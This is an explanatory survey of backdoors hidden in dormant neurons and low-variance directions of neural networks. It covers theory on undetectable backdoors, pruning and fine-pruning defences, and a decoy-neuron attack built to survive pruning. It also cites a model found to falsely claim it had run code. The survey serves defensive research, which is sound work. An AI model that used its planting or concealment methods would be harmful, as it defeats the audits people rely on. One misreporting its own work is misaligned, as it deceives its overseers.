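# Dormant neurons and low-variance subspaces as hiding places for backdoors and latent capabilities

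## What counts as a dormant neuron or a low-variance direction

A dormant neuron is a unit of a neural network whose output stays near zero on a given set of ordinary inputs. A low-variance direction is a combination of units whose value hardly changes across ordinary inputs. Both look idle in everyday use, and researchers suspect that they can hide a planted response to a secret signal, an ability that the model never displays, or knowledge that its developers tried to erase. If so, a developer might clean a model by deleting its idle parts. Which parts count as idle depends on the measure, and the literature uses at least three.

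### Neurons, weights and activations

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a sequence of layers. Each number in a layer is the activation of one neuron. To compute the next layer's activations a′, the network multiplies the current activations a by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of constants b and applies a simple nonlinear function φ, so a′ = φ(Wa + b). Training sets W and b, which then stay fixed while the activations change with every input. Fine-tuning is a further, usually short, round of training, and pruning means setting chosen neurons or weights to zero.

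One common choice of φ, the ReLU, outputs zero whenever its input is negative. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, call a neuron in such a network "active" when its output is above zero and "dormant" when it equals zero. Many language models use smoother functions that seldom give exactly zero, so for them "dormant" has to mean "near zero". The definition also has to specify a set of inputs, because a neuron that responds only to organic chemistry is dormant on a collection of recipes but active on a chemistry exam.

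### Backdoors, latent capabilities and unlearning

A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that someone plants in a model so that it appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Liu and colleagues reproduced one in a face-recognition network, using a particular pair of sunglasses as the trigger. They added the sunglasses to training photographs of 180 people and labelled all of these photographs as one target person. The trained network's accuracy on inputs without the trigger (its clean accuracy) was 97.8%, which is all a buyer would see when testing it on ordinary photographs. The planted behaviour appeared on 100% of inputs with the trigger (the attack success rate).

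Some attackers want any wrong answer rather than a specific one. For such an attack on traffic signs, Liu and colleagues define the success rate as one minus the ratio of accuracy on images with the trigger to accuracy on images without it. Success rates from different experiments therefore do not always measure the same thing.

A model can also have latent capabilities, which its weights support but ordinary use does not bring out, even if nobody planted them. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) distinguish fine-tuning that elicits a latent capability from fine-tuning that teaches a new one. They point out that a behavioural test may not reveal whether a capability is latent or absent. The amount of training needed to bring out the capability is a better clue to whether the model already had it.

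Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, used a similar clue to look for behaviours that a model does show, but only in contexts an auditor is unlikely to try. They used LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small update added to them, but they trained only 5% of the update's parameters. An earlier search through many prompts had found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely claims to have run code. The restricted training reached 64% of the full update's score on that behaviour, but 0% on angry outbursts and on recommending hard drugs, which the search had not found. Because Kane and colleagues picked the 5% at random, their result is evidence that a behaviour is present, but not of where it is in the model.

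Unlearning is training that aims to remove chosen knowledge from a model while keeping the rest. It uses a forget set of examples to forget and a retain set of examples to keep. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the ideal result as weights that carry no information about the forget set. Existing methods often fall short of this, because briefly fine-tuning the unlearned model can bring the knowledge back. Such fine-tuning is called a relearning attack.

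### Mean activation

The simplest way to find idle neurons is to run a dataset through the network and average each neuron's activation. Liu and colleagues rank neurons this way on clean inputs. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) normalises the average so that neurons in different layers can be compared, and calls a neuron τ-dormant if its score is at most a threshold τ. If activations can be negative, the average has to use absolute values, because a neuron at +5 on half the inputs and −5 on the other half is active but has a mean of zero.

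Even after accounting for sign, a neuron with a small activation can matter, because later layers may amplify it. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) therefore call a set of neurons dormant if switching it off barely changes the model's predictions on ordinary text. They tried two ways of choosing neurons in the last layer of two language models. Switching off the neurons that contributed least to the layer's output changed the predictions substantially more than switching off neurons chosen by a search that checked the predictions directly. With the search, they could switch off 128 neurons with almost no effect on the predictions. The direct check takes a lot of compute in a layer of 12,000 neurons, which helps explain why activation size remains a popular shortcut.

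A neuron's current activity also doesn't determine what it could do after more training. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) found that in newer reinforcement-learning networks, activation size often doesn't reflect how much a neuron can still learn.

### Variance along a direction

Think of a layer's activations on one input as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A dataset then gives a cloud of points. A direction in this space is a weighted combination of neurons, and a single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0. The activation covariance matrix C records how the activations vary together:

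C = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − ā)(aᵢ − ā)ᵀ

Here aᵢ is the list of activations on input i, and ā is their average over all n inputs. The variance along a direction v of length 1 is vᵀCv.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the cloud spreads most, then the direction of greatest spread at right angles to that, and so on until it has covered the whole space. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025), a tutorial for neuroscientists, explains that these directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix and that the eigenvalues are the variances along them. The directions with the most variance are the dominant components, and those with the least are the minor components, which together span the low-variance subspace. The researcher chooses the cut-off between the two groups.

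The choice matters because variance in trained models can be spread extremely unevenly across directions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in Pythia-160M, a small open language model, the top component's share of the variance is 5% where the text enters the network and 93% at layer 4. In untrained copies, it stays at about 4% to 5% at every layer. When one direction holds 93% of the variance, "low-variance" describes nearly all the rest of the space, including most of the model's computation at that layer.

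Some of that activity has a clear meaning. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that a direction separating true statements from false ones carried 1.01% of the variance on one task and 0.67% on another. That is small compared with the largest direction at right angles to it, which carried about a third, but large compared with the average direction, which carries well under a tenth of a percent in a space of several thousand dimensions. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports a signal for which of two datasets a model had trained on more recently. This signal looks fainter, because the two groups overlapped completely on the top two components.

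In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) tested GPT-2, a small language model, with only its dominant principal components kept. Keeping 8 of 768 dimensions preserved about 95% of the variance, but perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 47 to 3,441. With 256 dimensions and about 99.9% of the variance, perplexity was still 145. Salfati's explanation is that a direction's importance is its variance multiplied by the output's sensitivity to it, and PCA measures only the variance. The experiment removed hundreds of directions at once, so it does not show that any particular one matters.

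### Singular values of the weights

Unlike the previous two measures, which need data, singular values can be computed from the weights alone. Any weight matrix rotates its input, stretches or shrinks it by a fixed factor along each of a set of perpendicular axes, and rotates it again. These factors are the singular values, and the singular value decomposition, W = USVᵀ, gives both the factors and their axes. A small singular value means that the matrix shrinks any input component along that axis to nearly zero, whether or not real inputs have such a component.

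Singular value decomposition can be applied to a weight matrix or to a table of centred activations, where it yields the principal components. Because the calculation is the same, the two uses are easy to confuse, and "spectral pruning" can mean deleting either directions with little activation variance or directions with small singular values in the weights.

In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) compared the axes of weight matrices with the eigenvectors of the activation covariance. In some matrices the two matched strongly at both ends of the range of singular values, and in others they hardly matched at all. They also deleted singular values a tenth at a time from a larger version of the Pythia model above. In the matrices that lead into and out of the feed-forward layers, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing a tenth from the middle.

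### Low on one measure, high on another

If the next layer multiplies each of three neurons by its own weight and passes each result on separately, the weight matrix is diagonal and its singular values are the three weights.

| Neuron | Activation on clean inputs | Mean | Variance | Singular value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | always 0 (but 8 on triggered inputs) | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| B | always 8 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
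| C | 0 on half of them, 4 on the other half | 2 | 4 | 0.1 |

A defender who prunes by mean activation deletes A first, which removes the backdoor. A defender who prunes by variance cannot tell A from B. Pruning by singular value deletes C and leaves the backdoor intact, so it still outputs 80 whenever the trigger appears.

A layer can have a low-variance direction without having any dormant neurons. If two neurons always have the same activation as each other, 0 on some inputs and 4 on others, both are active, but the difference between their activations is always 0. An attacker could encode a signal in that difference by raising one activation and lowering the other, and a search for dormant neurons would flag neither neuron.

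Published work sometimes conflates the measures. *ATAAT* (2026), which concerns backdoors in models that control robots, selects dormant neurons with an activation threshold and then attributes their usefulness to their low variance. Inferring low variance from dormancy is usually safe, because a neuron whose activation is never negative, has a tiny mean and has no very large peaks must also have a small variance. But low variance does not imply dormancy, as neuron B shows.

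The choice of data can also change whether a single neuron counts as dormant or low-variance. On clean inputs, neuron A has a variance of 0 (in a real network, near 0). If 5% of the inputs carry the trigger, its mean becomes 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 and its variance becomes 0.05 × 0.95 × 64 = 3.04. If the other neurons in the layer have variances around 1, A moves from the bottom of the variance ranking to the top, even though the network hasn't changed. A's variance would exceed its neighbours' once about 1.6% of inputs carried the trigger. If only one input in a thousand did, its variance would be 0.06 and it would still look idle.

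In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) measured an image classifier's activations on pictures of birds, first alone and then with poisoned pictures of planes mixed in. The three largest singular values of the activations were 1,194, 1,116 and 968 for the birds alone, and 1,613, 1,207 and 1,130 for the mixture. The poison seems to have added a new top direction and moved the previous first and second down one place, with their values almost unchanged. A defender who has the poisoned examples should therefore look for them among the dominant components, but clean data alone does not contain this signal.

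### Three claims

The suspicion about idle parts bundles together three claims:

- Hidden behaviour settles in idle parts through ordinary training, with nobody choosing the location.
- An attacker can put hidden behaviour there deliberately.
- Deleting idle parts removes hidden behaviour.

An attacker who plants a backdoor in dormant neurons shows that those neurons can hold one, but not that training alone would put one there, because the attacker chose the neurons. Zeng and colleagues planted a backdoor this way. They note that the neurons' low impact makes them candidates for pruning, but this doesn't establish that a given pruning rule would remove the planted behaviour. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, reports that backdoors planted in the least-used parameters last longer in federated learning, where many participants train a model jointly. That finding concerns whether backdoors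 survive further training, not whether they survive pruning.

Liu and colleagues found that the sunglasses backdoor activated neurons that were dormant on clean photographs, though nobody had steered it to them. They then built an attack that forces clean and triggered inputs to use the same neurons. So an attacker who expects pruning can keep a backdoor out of dormant neurons, even if it would settle there by default. These results cover only planted behaviour. Latent capabilities and half-erased knowledge come from different training and may settle elsewhere.

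Removal is the most important claim in practice, but stopping a behaviour by deleting a component is weak evidence that the behaviour was located there. A behaviour usually depends on a series of computations across several layers, and disrupting any one of them stops it, including those that much of the model's ordinary work also uses. A failed deletion is just as hard to interpret. The behaviour may be located in active neurons, or a second copy may exist elsewhere. The defender's supposedly clean data may also have contained some triggered inputs, which would have made neuron A, with its variance of 3.04, look too active to delete.

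## What theory says about hiding behaviour in rarely used parts

The suspicion that backdoors could hide in idle parts of a network starts from the idea that nobody will notice a change to something the network hardly uses. A short calculation makes this idea exact for a single layer. Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that some backdoors escape every efficient test, even when the tester has all the weights.

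### The cost of a change on clean data

Take a layer that multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, and suppose an attacker adds ΔW to the weights. The layer's output then changes by ΔWx. Averaged over clean inputs, the squared length of this change is

E‖ΔWx‖² = tr(ΔW Σ ΔWᵀ), with Σ = E[xxᵀ]

Here E is the average over clean inputs, and tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The squared length of any vector u equals tr(uuᵀ). Setting u = ΔWx gives tr(ΔW xxᵀ ΔWᵀ), and averaging affects only xxᵀ.

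Σ, the second-moment matrix, equals the covariance matrix C plus x̄x̄ᵀ, where x̄ is the average input. A direction therefore has a small second moment only if clean inputs have both little spread and an average near zero along it. Neuron B in the earlier table is always 8, so its variance is 0 but its second moment is 64. If an attacker also subtracts ΔWx̄ from the layer's constants b, the mean squared change in the layer's output on clean inputs falls to tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ), and low variance alone is enough to keep that change small.

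The simplest change has the form ΔW = avᵀ, where v is a unit eigenvector of Σ with eigenvalue λ. For an input x, this change adds (vᵀx)a to the layer's output. The average squared size of this addition on clean data is λ‖a‖².

Suppose λ = 0.0001, so that a clean input typically has a component of about 0.01 along v, and the trigger produces a component of 5. The squared response to the trigger is then 25‖a‖², which is 250,000 times the typical squared response to a clean input. If a has length 10, the output moves by about 0.1 on a clean input and by 50 on a triggered one.

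A small λ also limits how often clean data can set off the backdoor. If a share p of clean inputs had a component of at least 5 in size, they would contribute at least 25p to λ. When λ is 0.0001, p can therefore be at most 0.0001/25, or one input in 250,000.

### Testing, fine-tuning and deletion

With these numbers, a test set of 10,000 clean inputs has at most a 4% chance of including one that moves the layer's output as far as the trigger does. The calculation covers only that layer. Later layers could amplify a small change, as Salfati's experiment with GPT-2 suggests, which might lower clean accuracy. An attacker has to check for this but can use ordinary test data.

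Fine-tuning on clean data barely alters the planted change either. For one input, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is gxᵀ, where g is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. The part that acts on v is g(vᵀx). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average over clean inputs has a length of at most √λ times the root-mean-square length of g. That factor is 0.01 when λ = 0.0001, compared with 1 when λ = 1. The average may be even smaller, because positive and negative terms may cancel. If fine-tuning only trains the layer to reproduce its original outputs, the gradient on a is λa, so the planted change fades at a rate proportional to λ.

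A dormant neuron in a ReLU network gets no gradient. When its input is negative, the slope of the ReLU is zero, so no gradient reaches its incoming weights. Its activation is also zero, and the gradient on its outgoing weights is a multiple of that activation, so they get no gradient either.

Real fine-tuning can disturb a backdoor in other ways. Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each step, whatever the data. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, which makes the steps from small gradients larger. Changes to earlier layers may also stop the trigger from producing its component along v. The gradient argument therefore implies that a backdoor in a quiet direction will fade slowly, not that it will be permanent.

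If the defender deletes v from the layer's input, the output changes by −(vᵀx)(Wv + a), where W is the original matrix. If the original layer made little use of v, then Wv is small compared with a, and the mean squared change on clean data is about λ‖a‖², the same as when the change was planted. This is the best theoretical argument for pruning, because it means that when a change planted along v has little effect on clean outputs, the defender can delete v with similarly little effect.

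The defender doesn't know which direction to delete, and the harm from deleting many of them adds up. Σ is also hard to estimate from little data. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, 500 clean examples leave at least 3,596 directions with a measured second moment of exactly zero. Many of those may be active on inputs outside the sample, so the defender can wrongly conclude that they are idle.

### What the calculation leaves open

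The calculation shows how easily a change can be hidden in a particular place, but neither attackers nor training has to choose the easiest place. The pruning-aware attack of Liu and colleagues, for example, deliberately avoids dormant neurons. A backdoor that uses v also needs some earlier layer to turn the trigger, such as a pair of sunglasses, into a large component along v, where ordinary faces have very little. If no layer does this, v is useless for the backdoor, even though a change is easy to hide there.

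When an attacker poisons the training data, the relevant Σ includes the poisoned examples. As with neuron A, a 5% share of them is enough to make v a heavily used direction. It then gets a strong gradient during the poisoned training but little once the defender switches to clean data, so poisoning can quickly store behaviour along v that clean fine-tuning hardly changes. But the poisoned examples also produce gradients along every other direction in which they differ from clean ones, including directions that clean inputs use heavily. The calculation doesn't predict how training will divide the behaviour among all these directions.

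*A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) treats the spare capacity a backdoor could use as a property of the whole learning problem. In its model of attacks on binary classifiers, vulnerability depends on "memorization capacity", roughly how freely a class of models can fit arbitrary labels on inputs that ordinary data doesn't cover. This result concerns whether a backdoor can exist, and doesn't identify which neurons or directions a defender should search.

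### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that even reading the weights can fail to reveal a backdoor. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company returns an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key that lets it flip the decision on any application by slightly altering the application.

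They call such a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the returned classifier from one that honest training would have produced. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in a security parameter, such as the key length. It cannot tell the classifiers apart if its advantage over guessing shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in that parameter.

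"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows how to add a backdoor to any model and hide it from testers who can only submit inputs and see outputs. Without the secret key, these testers cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. The result assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist. The added component checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature, and someone who examines the network's structure may well notice it.

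This component is an extreme case of dormancy. In the simplest version, the unit that activates on a valid signature stays at zero on every input that a tester without the key can find. No black-box test can therefore detect the backdoor. But someone with access to the network's internals could remove it simply by pruning inactive units, at least if its designer didn't plan for pruning.

White-box undetectability is a much stronger guarantee, because the tester gets the network's complete description, including its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues proved it for two kinds of network with one hidden layer. In both, the first layer's weights are random and fixed, and training only sets how the network uses the resulting features. The attacker runs the prescribed training on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. For cosine features, the proof assumes that certain problems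 about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, and for ReLU features, it assumes that sparse principal component analysis is hard.

Sparse PCA, in the form used here, is a guessing game. A player receives m lists of d numbers, all drawn from one of two distributions:

N(0, I) or N(0, I + θvvᵀ)

Under N(0, I), every number is independent noise with variance 1. Under the alternative, the lists have extra variance θ along a secret direction v that has only k non-zero entries. With enough lists, a player who knew v could tell the two cases apart by measuring the variance along it. A player who doesn't know v can't try every candidate, because for d = 1,000 and k = 31 there are about 10⁵⁹ ways to choose the positions of the non-zero entries alone.

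The theorem assumes that no shortcut exists when k is below about √d, m is proportional to d and θ stays bounded. The large number of possibilities doesn't prove this by itself. The planted clique problem supports the assumption. The task is to detect whether a random graph contains a small hidden group of nodes that are all connected to one another, and researchers have long believed that no efficient algorithm can do this for groups this small.

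In the theorem, each list holds the incoming weights of one hidden neuron. Honest training draws them from pure noise, and the attacker draws them from the distribution with the secret direction. An efficient backdoor detector would therefore also win the guessing game. The theorem thus rules out every efficient detector, existing or not yet invented, including the spectral test of Tran and colleagues.

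However, the hiding place is not idle in the sense of the previous section. The extra variance is in the weights, across neurons, and not in the activations on clean data. About half of the hidden neurons fire on a typical input, as in a network without the backdoor, so searching for dormant neurons would not reveal the backdoor. The direction v is hard to find because there are so many candidates, and ranking them by variance on clean inputs need not place v near the bottom.

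Under the theorem, pruning could still destroy such a backdoor by luck. But pruning is an efficient computation, so a pruned backdoored network remains indistinguishable from a pruned network that was trained honestly. A defender without the key could not confirm that the pruning had worked.

Goldwasser and colleagues also showed how to convert any network into one that computes the same function but never changes under gradient descent, whatever the loss. The new network is similar in size and has one more layer. The conversion works for the signature backdoor, but they left open how far the white-box backdoors can survive further training. In practice, a network that learns nothing from fine-tuning should make its owner suspicious.

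### Extensions and limits since 2022

Nobody deploys networks with a single random hidden layer, so later work has tried to extend the result to more realistic ones. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) starts with an ordinarily trained image classifier, alters its final layers along secret sparse directions, and masks the changes with random noise. Its explanation, which matches the calculation above, is that the changes have almost no effect on clean inputs because those inputs have almost no component along the secret directions.

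Trained weights don't come from a known distribution, so Choudhary and colleagues had to choose a clean model to compare with the backdoored one. They use the original classifier with noise added but no backdoor, and prove that distinguishing it from the backdoored classifier is as hard as sparse PCA. The guarantee is weaker than the one from 2022. A detector's advantage goes to zero as the layers get wider, but the theorem gives no rate.

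On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the attack succeeded on 93.5% to 99.6% of triggered images, depending on the network. On traffic signs, it succeeded on 61% to 75%. Three published detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

The backdoor lowered accuracy on clean images much more in some networks than in others. A vision transformer lost only 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, but ResNet-18, a common image network, fell from 86.8% to 78.3%, while the version with only noise added stayed at 86.8%. A defender who knew what accuracy to expect could often have told the two ResNet-18 versions apart by testing them on clean images. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns increasingly wide layers, but it does mean that the theorem's guarantee doesn't extend to networks of this size.

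Choudhary and colleagues also fine-tuned the backdoored models for 20 passes over 1% of the training data. Two of the three CIFAR-10 networks kept an attack success rate of at least 99%, as expected from the gradient argument. But the rate for ResNet-18 on traffic signs fell from 60.8% to 21.9%. One possible reason is that the attack picks its directions largely at random, so they may not be the ones that clean data activates least.

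*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also extends the cryptographic approach to convolutional and transformer classifiers. The theory is less complete for language models. The same paper describes an earlier construction in which no efficient search can elicit the planted behaviour, even with access to the weights, but the behaviour's presence in the weights is not provably hidden. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) discuss another construction that does hide its presence, but it relies on cryptography that is far from practical, and even models without a backdoor must contain scrambled circuits.

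Bogdanov and colleagues themselves proved a form of undetectability that doesn't depend on the tester's computing power. Their backdoored and honest networks have almost the same probability distribution, so even unlimited computation gives a tester only a small advantage. The result covers deep networks under three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed random matrix with many more inputs than outputs.
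- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range.

The backdoor is a secret list of whole numbers, z. Adding z to any input changes the input substantially but leaves the output almost the same, so the backdoor's owner cannot use z to choose the label the network assigns.

This backdoor uses an idle direction in the weights rather than in the data, because the first layer maps the vector z almost to zero. Any matrix with more inputs than outputs maps some directions exactly to zero, and ordinary linear algebra finds them easily. Finding one made of small whole numbers is hard, and the security proof relies on that difficulty. A defender who computed the singular values would see many directions that map to zero, as in any network of this shape without a backdoor, but would not learn z.

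Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a weakness in the 2022 result for cosine features. Someone without the key can efficiently find altered inputs that work better than the key holder's, so the backdoor gives its owner no special power even if it is undetectable.

All of these attackers control the weights or the random numbers. Most published backdoors instead come from poisoned data, for which the theoretical results are more favourable to the defender. Goldwasser and colleagues suspected that poisoning would not produce undetectable backdoors, because of spectral tests. Kaneko (2026) proved a related limit in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, for attackers who install a trigger rule only through the labels of training examples. If training on 1,000 labelled examples produces a model that fires on the right inputs, then the training procedure has learned the rule, and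 a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure. Poisoning therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn.

Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. When the rule depended on one secret position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction became more successful together as the number of examples grew. Both stayed at chance when Kaneko used a rule that is cryptographically hard to learn.

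But the defender needs labelled examples of triggered inputs, which most defenders lack. The theorem also covers only reconstructing the trigger rule. A defender might be able to detect or remove a backdoor without knowing its rule, and knowing the rule might not show which weights to delete.

### Removal without detection

A backdoor that can't be detected may still be removable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this removal to hand-washing, which gets rid of unseen germs and does no harm if there are none. They seek a procedure that takes any sufficiently accurate model, backdoored or not, and returns essentially the same clean predictions, so the attacker's choices don't affect the result. The defender can check the model's average accuracy with a few random examples, so the only remaining assumption is about the true relation between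 inputs and labels.

They prove this is possible for three classes of relation. The easiest to picture is a nearly linear relation, where the label is close to a weighted sum of n input features and the inputs are spread evenly over a bounded convex region. To get a clean answer for a suspicious input x*, the defender draws two random points that lie on a line with x*, queries the model at both, and extrapolates to x*. Each point, taken alone, looks like an ordinary random input, and the attacker cannot have corrupted the answers at most random inputs without ruining the model's accuracy. The defender repeats this and takes the median to limit the effect of occasional bad answers.

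The method needs no labelled data, and the number of questions doesn't grow with n, the number of features, whereas learning the relation from scratch takes a number of examples at least proportional to n. But extrapolation magnifies errors, so to guarantee an answer within δ of the clean one, the basic version needs a model accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs. With 1,000 features, the model's error on those inputs has to be 20,000 times smaller than the error the defender will accept in the answer. A refined version does somewhat better if the noise in the true labels is harmless.

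The same idea works for polynomials of low degree d, with d + 1 points on the line. The errors then grow by a factor of order (nd²)ᵈ, which is about 16 million for a quadratic in n = 1,000 features.

The third class consists of "Fourier-heavy" functions of yes-or-no inputs. Any function of such inputs can be written as a weighted sum of products of inputs, with each input written as +1 or −1, and it is Fourier-heavy if none of its non-zero weights is too small. The class includes shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few of their inputs. Any model that is accurate enough must put noticeable weight on the same products as the true function, whatever its backdoor. The defender can therefore find these products by querying the model, then re-estimate their weights from trusted data. This produces a whole clean model rather than one clean answer at a time. For trees whose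 depth is the logarithm of n, this method takes polynomial time, while the standard method of learning such functions from random examples takes longer than any polynomial.

These problems are small and orderly, and nobody has shown that photographs or text fit any of the three classes. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary, and they show that no method of this kind can be secure for every data distribution. Their methods recompute the model's answers from its other answers without examining its internals, so the proofs don't support deleting dormant neurons or low-variance directions.

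*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) sets a limit on defences that do look inside the network. It studies a game in which the attacker's strategy must work for a randomly chosen trigger. If both sides have unlimited computing power, defending is exactly as hard as learning the function from scratch. With realistic limits on computation, defending is strictly easier than learning, but it becomes impossible for classes of functions rich enough to support obfuscation, which means scrambling a program so that it still runs but nobody can work out how. Large neural networks can in principle run scrambled programs, so no defence can work for every network an attacker might build. Ordinary training isn't designed to produce scrambled programs, and whether pruning works on the networks it does produce has to be tested by experiment.

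## Pruning dormant neurons in networks with planted backdoors

Theory doesn't predict where ordinary training will put a backdoor, so researchers plant backdoors in networks, prune the networks and measure what remains. The first results suggested that backdoors are in dormant neurons and disappear when a defender deletes those neurons. Later experiments found that backdoors can also be in active neurons, and that a backdoor can stop working while much of it stays in the network.

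### Three backdoors and one pruning rule

Liu and colleagues consider a customer who hires an outside company to train a network. The company controls the whole training process, but the customer keeps some clean data to check the result. Liu and colleagues acted as the dishonest company and planted three backdoors, including the sunglasses-triggered face-recognition backdoor described earlier.

Another backdoor was in a network that recognises spoken digits. Its trigger is a noise pattern that makes the network answer with the next digit up (9 becomes 0). The training set had 3,000 clean recordings and 300 triggered ones. After training, the network recognised 99% of clean digits, and the attack succeeded on 77% of triggered ones.

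The last backdoor was in a network that finds traffic signs in photographs and sorts them into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. Its trigger was a Post-it note on the sign. For every training image, Liu and colleagues added a copy with the note and a randomly chosen wrong label, so any wrong answer counted as a successful attack. Clean accuracy was 85% and the attack success rate was 99%.

All three networks are convolutional, so each layer slides small filters over its input. Each filter produces a grid of activations called a channel. In this work, a "neuron" is a whole channel, and pruning a neuron deletes that channel.

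To prune the network, the customer runs the clean data through it and records each neuron's average activation. The customer then deletes neurons from least to most active and measures clean accuracy after each deletion. Pruning stops when clean accuracy falls below a chosen threshold. Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer, because features are more sparsely encoded in later layers and deleting a neuron there has more effect.

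Pruning went through roughly three phases. At first nothing changed, because the deleted neurons responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs. Then attack success dropped sharply while clean accuracy held steady, because pruning had reached neurons that responded to the trigger but not to clean inputs. Finally, clean accuracy began to fall.

Attack success dropped sharply only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been pruned. A customer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure this drop, so the only safe course is to keep pruning until clean accuracy falls. When Liu and colleagues stopped at a loss of about 4% in clean accuracy, attack success had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

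Deleting most of a layer might break a backdoor wherever it was, so these figures alone are weak evidence of its location. The activations are better evidence, because in both the speech and face networks the trigger activated neurons that were dormant on clean inputs.

### Decoy neurons

Liu and colleagues then asked what an attacker would do after learning about this defence. Their answer was an attack in four steps:

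1. Train the network on clean data.
2. Delete its dormant neurons.
3. Train the smaller network on poisoned data. If it can't learn both the ordinary task and the backdoor, put a deleted neuron back and try again.
4. Put back the remaining deleted neurons, with their constants lowered so that they stay silent on clean inputs.

The neurons from the last step are decoys. They take no part in the backdoor, but they are the least active in the layer, so the customer deletes them first. Their weights are the same as in an honestly trained network, so inspecting them reveals nothing suspicious.

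In the face network, about 84% of the last convolutional layer's neurons were now dormant on both clean and triggered photographs. Both kinds of photograph activated the same small group of neurons. The corresponding group made up about 15% of the layer in the speech network and about 3% in the traffic-sign network.

Pruning the least active neurons no longer worked. In face recognition, attack success stayed high until clean accuracy had dropped below 23%. In speech recognition, reducing attack success to 13% now lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% before. In traffic sign recognition, the attack still worked after pruning.

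The same neurons can serve both clean inputs and the backdoor because a ReLU neuron's output can be any non-negative number, and the backdoor can depend on how strongly the neuron fires. The backdoor can also work by silencing neurons that clean inputs normally activate. This attack requires control over the training process, which someone who only adds poisoned examples to a dataset doesn't have.

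### Adding fine-tuning

Fine-pruning, the defence that Liu and colleagues recommend, prunes the network and then fine-tunes it on clean data. Each step is meant to deal with backdoors that the other misses. Fine-tuning alone should hardly change a backdoor in dormant neurons, because clean inputs give those neurons almost no gradient, but pruning deletes them. Decoys protect a backdoor from pruning, but the backdoor must then be in neurons that clean inputs activate, where fine-tuning can change it.

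Liu and colleagues measured these attack success rates:

| Network | Attack | Untreated | Fine-tuned only | Fine-pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | With decoys | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech | With decoys | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | With decoys | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

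Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, and it raised clean accuracy on traffic signs. The traffic-sign attack was the hardest to stop. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the attacker having an easier goal, since any wrong answer counted as a success.

The gradient explanation fits only some of these results. Fine-tuning alone barely affected the ordinary traffic-sign backdoor, as expected, but it completely removed the ordinary face backdoor, which also used dormant neurons. The speech network with decoys is also puzzling. Its backdoor was in active neurons, yet fine-tuning alone left attack success at 52%, while pruning before fine-tuning brought it to zero. Deleting decoys that did nothing shouldn't have made such a difference, so perhaps the pruning also removed some neurons that the backdoor used.

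Liu and colleagues don't guarantee that their defense removes the backdoor. Fine-tuning starts from weights the attacker chose, and the attacker may be able to find weights from which training on clean data converges without removing the backdoor. They suggest adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise would certainly erase the backdoor, but fine-tuning would then amount to training the network from scratch.

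### Other ways to choose neurons

A defender would ideally delete the neurons that respond most to the trigger. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, call this response the trigger-activated change. For neuron k and n test images, it is

TACₖ = (1/n) Σ ‖Fₖ(xᵢ) − Fₖ(xᵢ with trigger)‖

where Fₖ(x) is the neuron's output on image x. Computing it requires the trigger, which the defender doesn't have. Low activity on clean data is one substitute for it, and later researchers have tried several others.

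#### Sensitivity to changes in the weights

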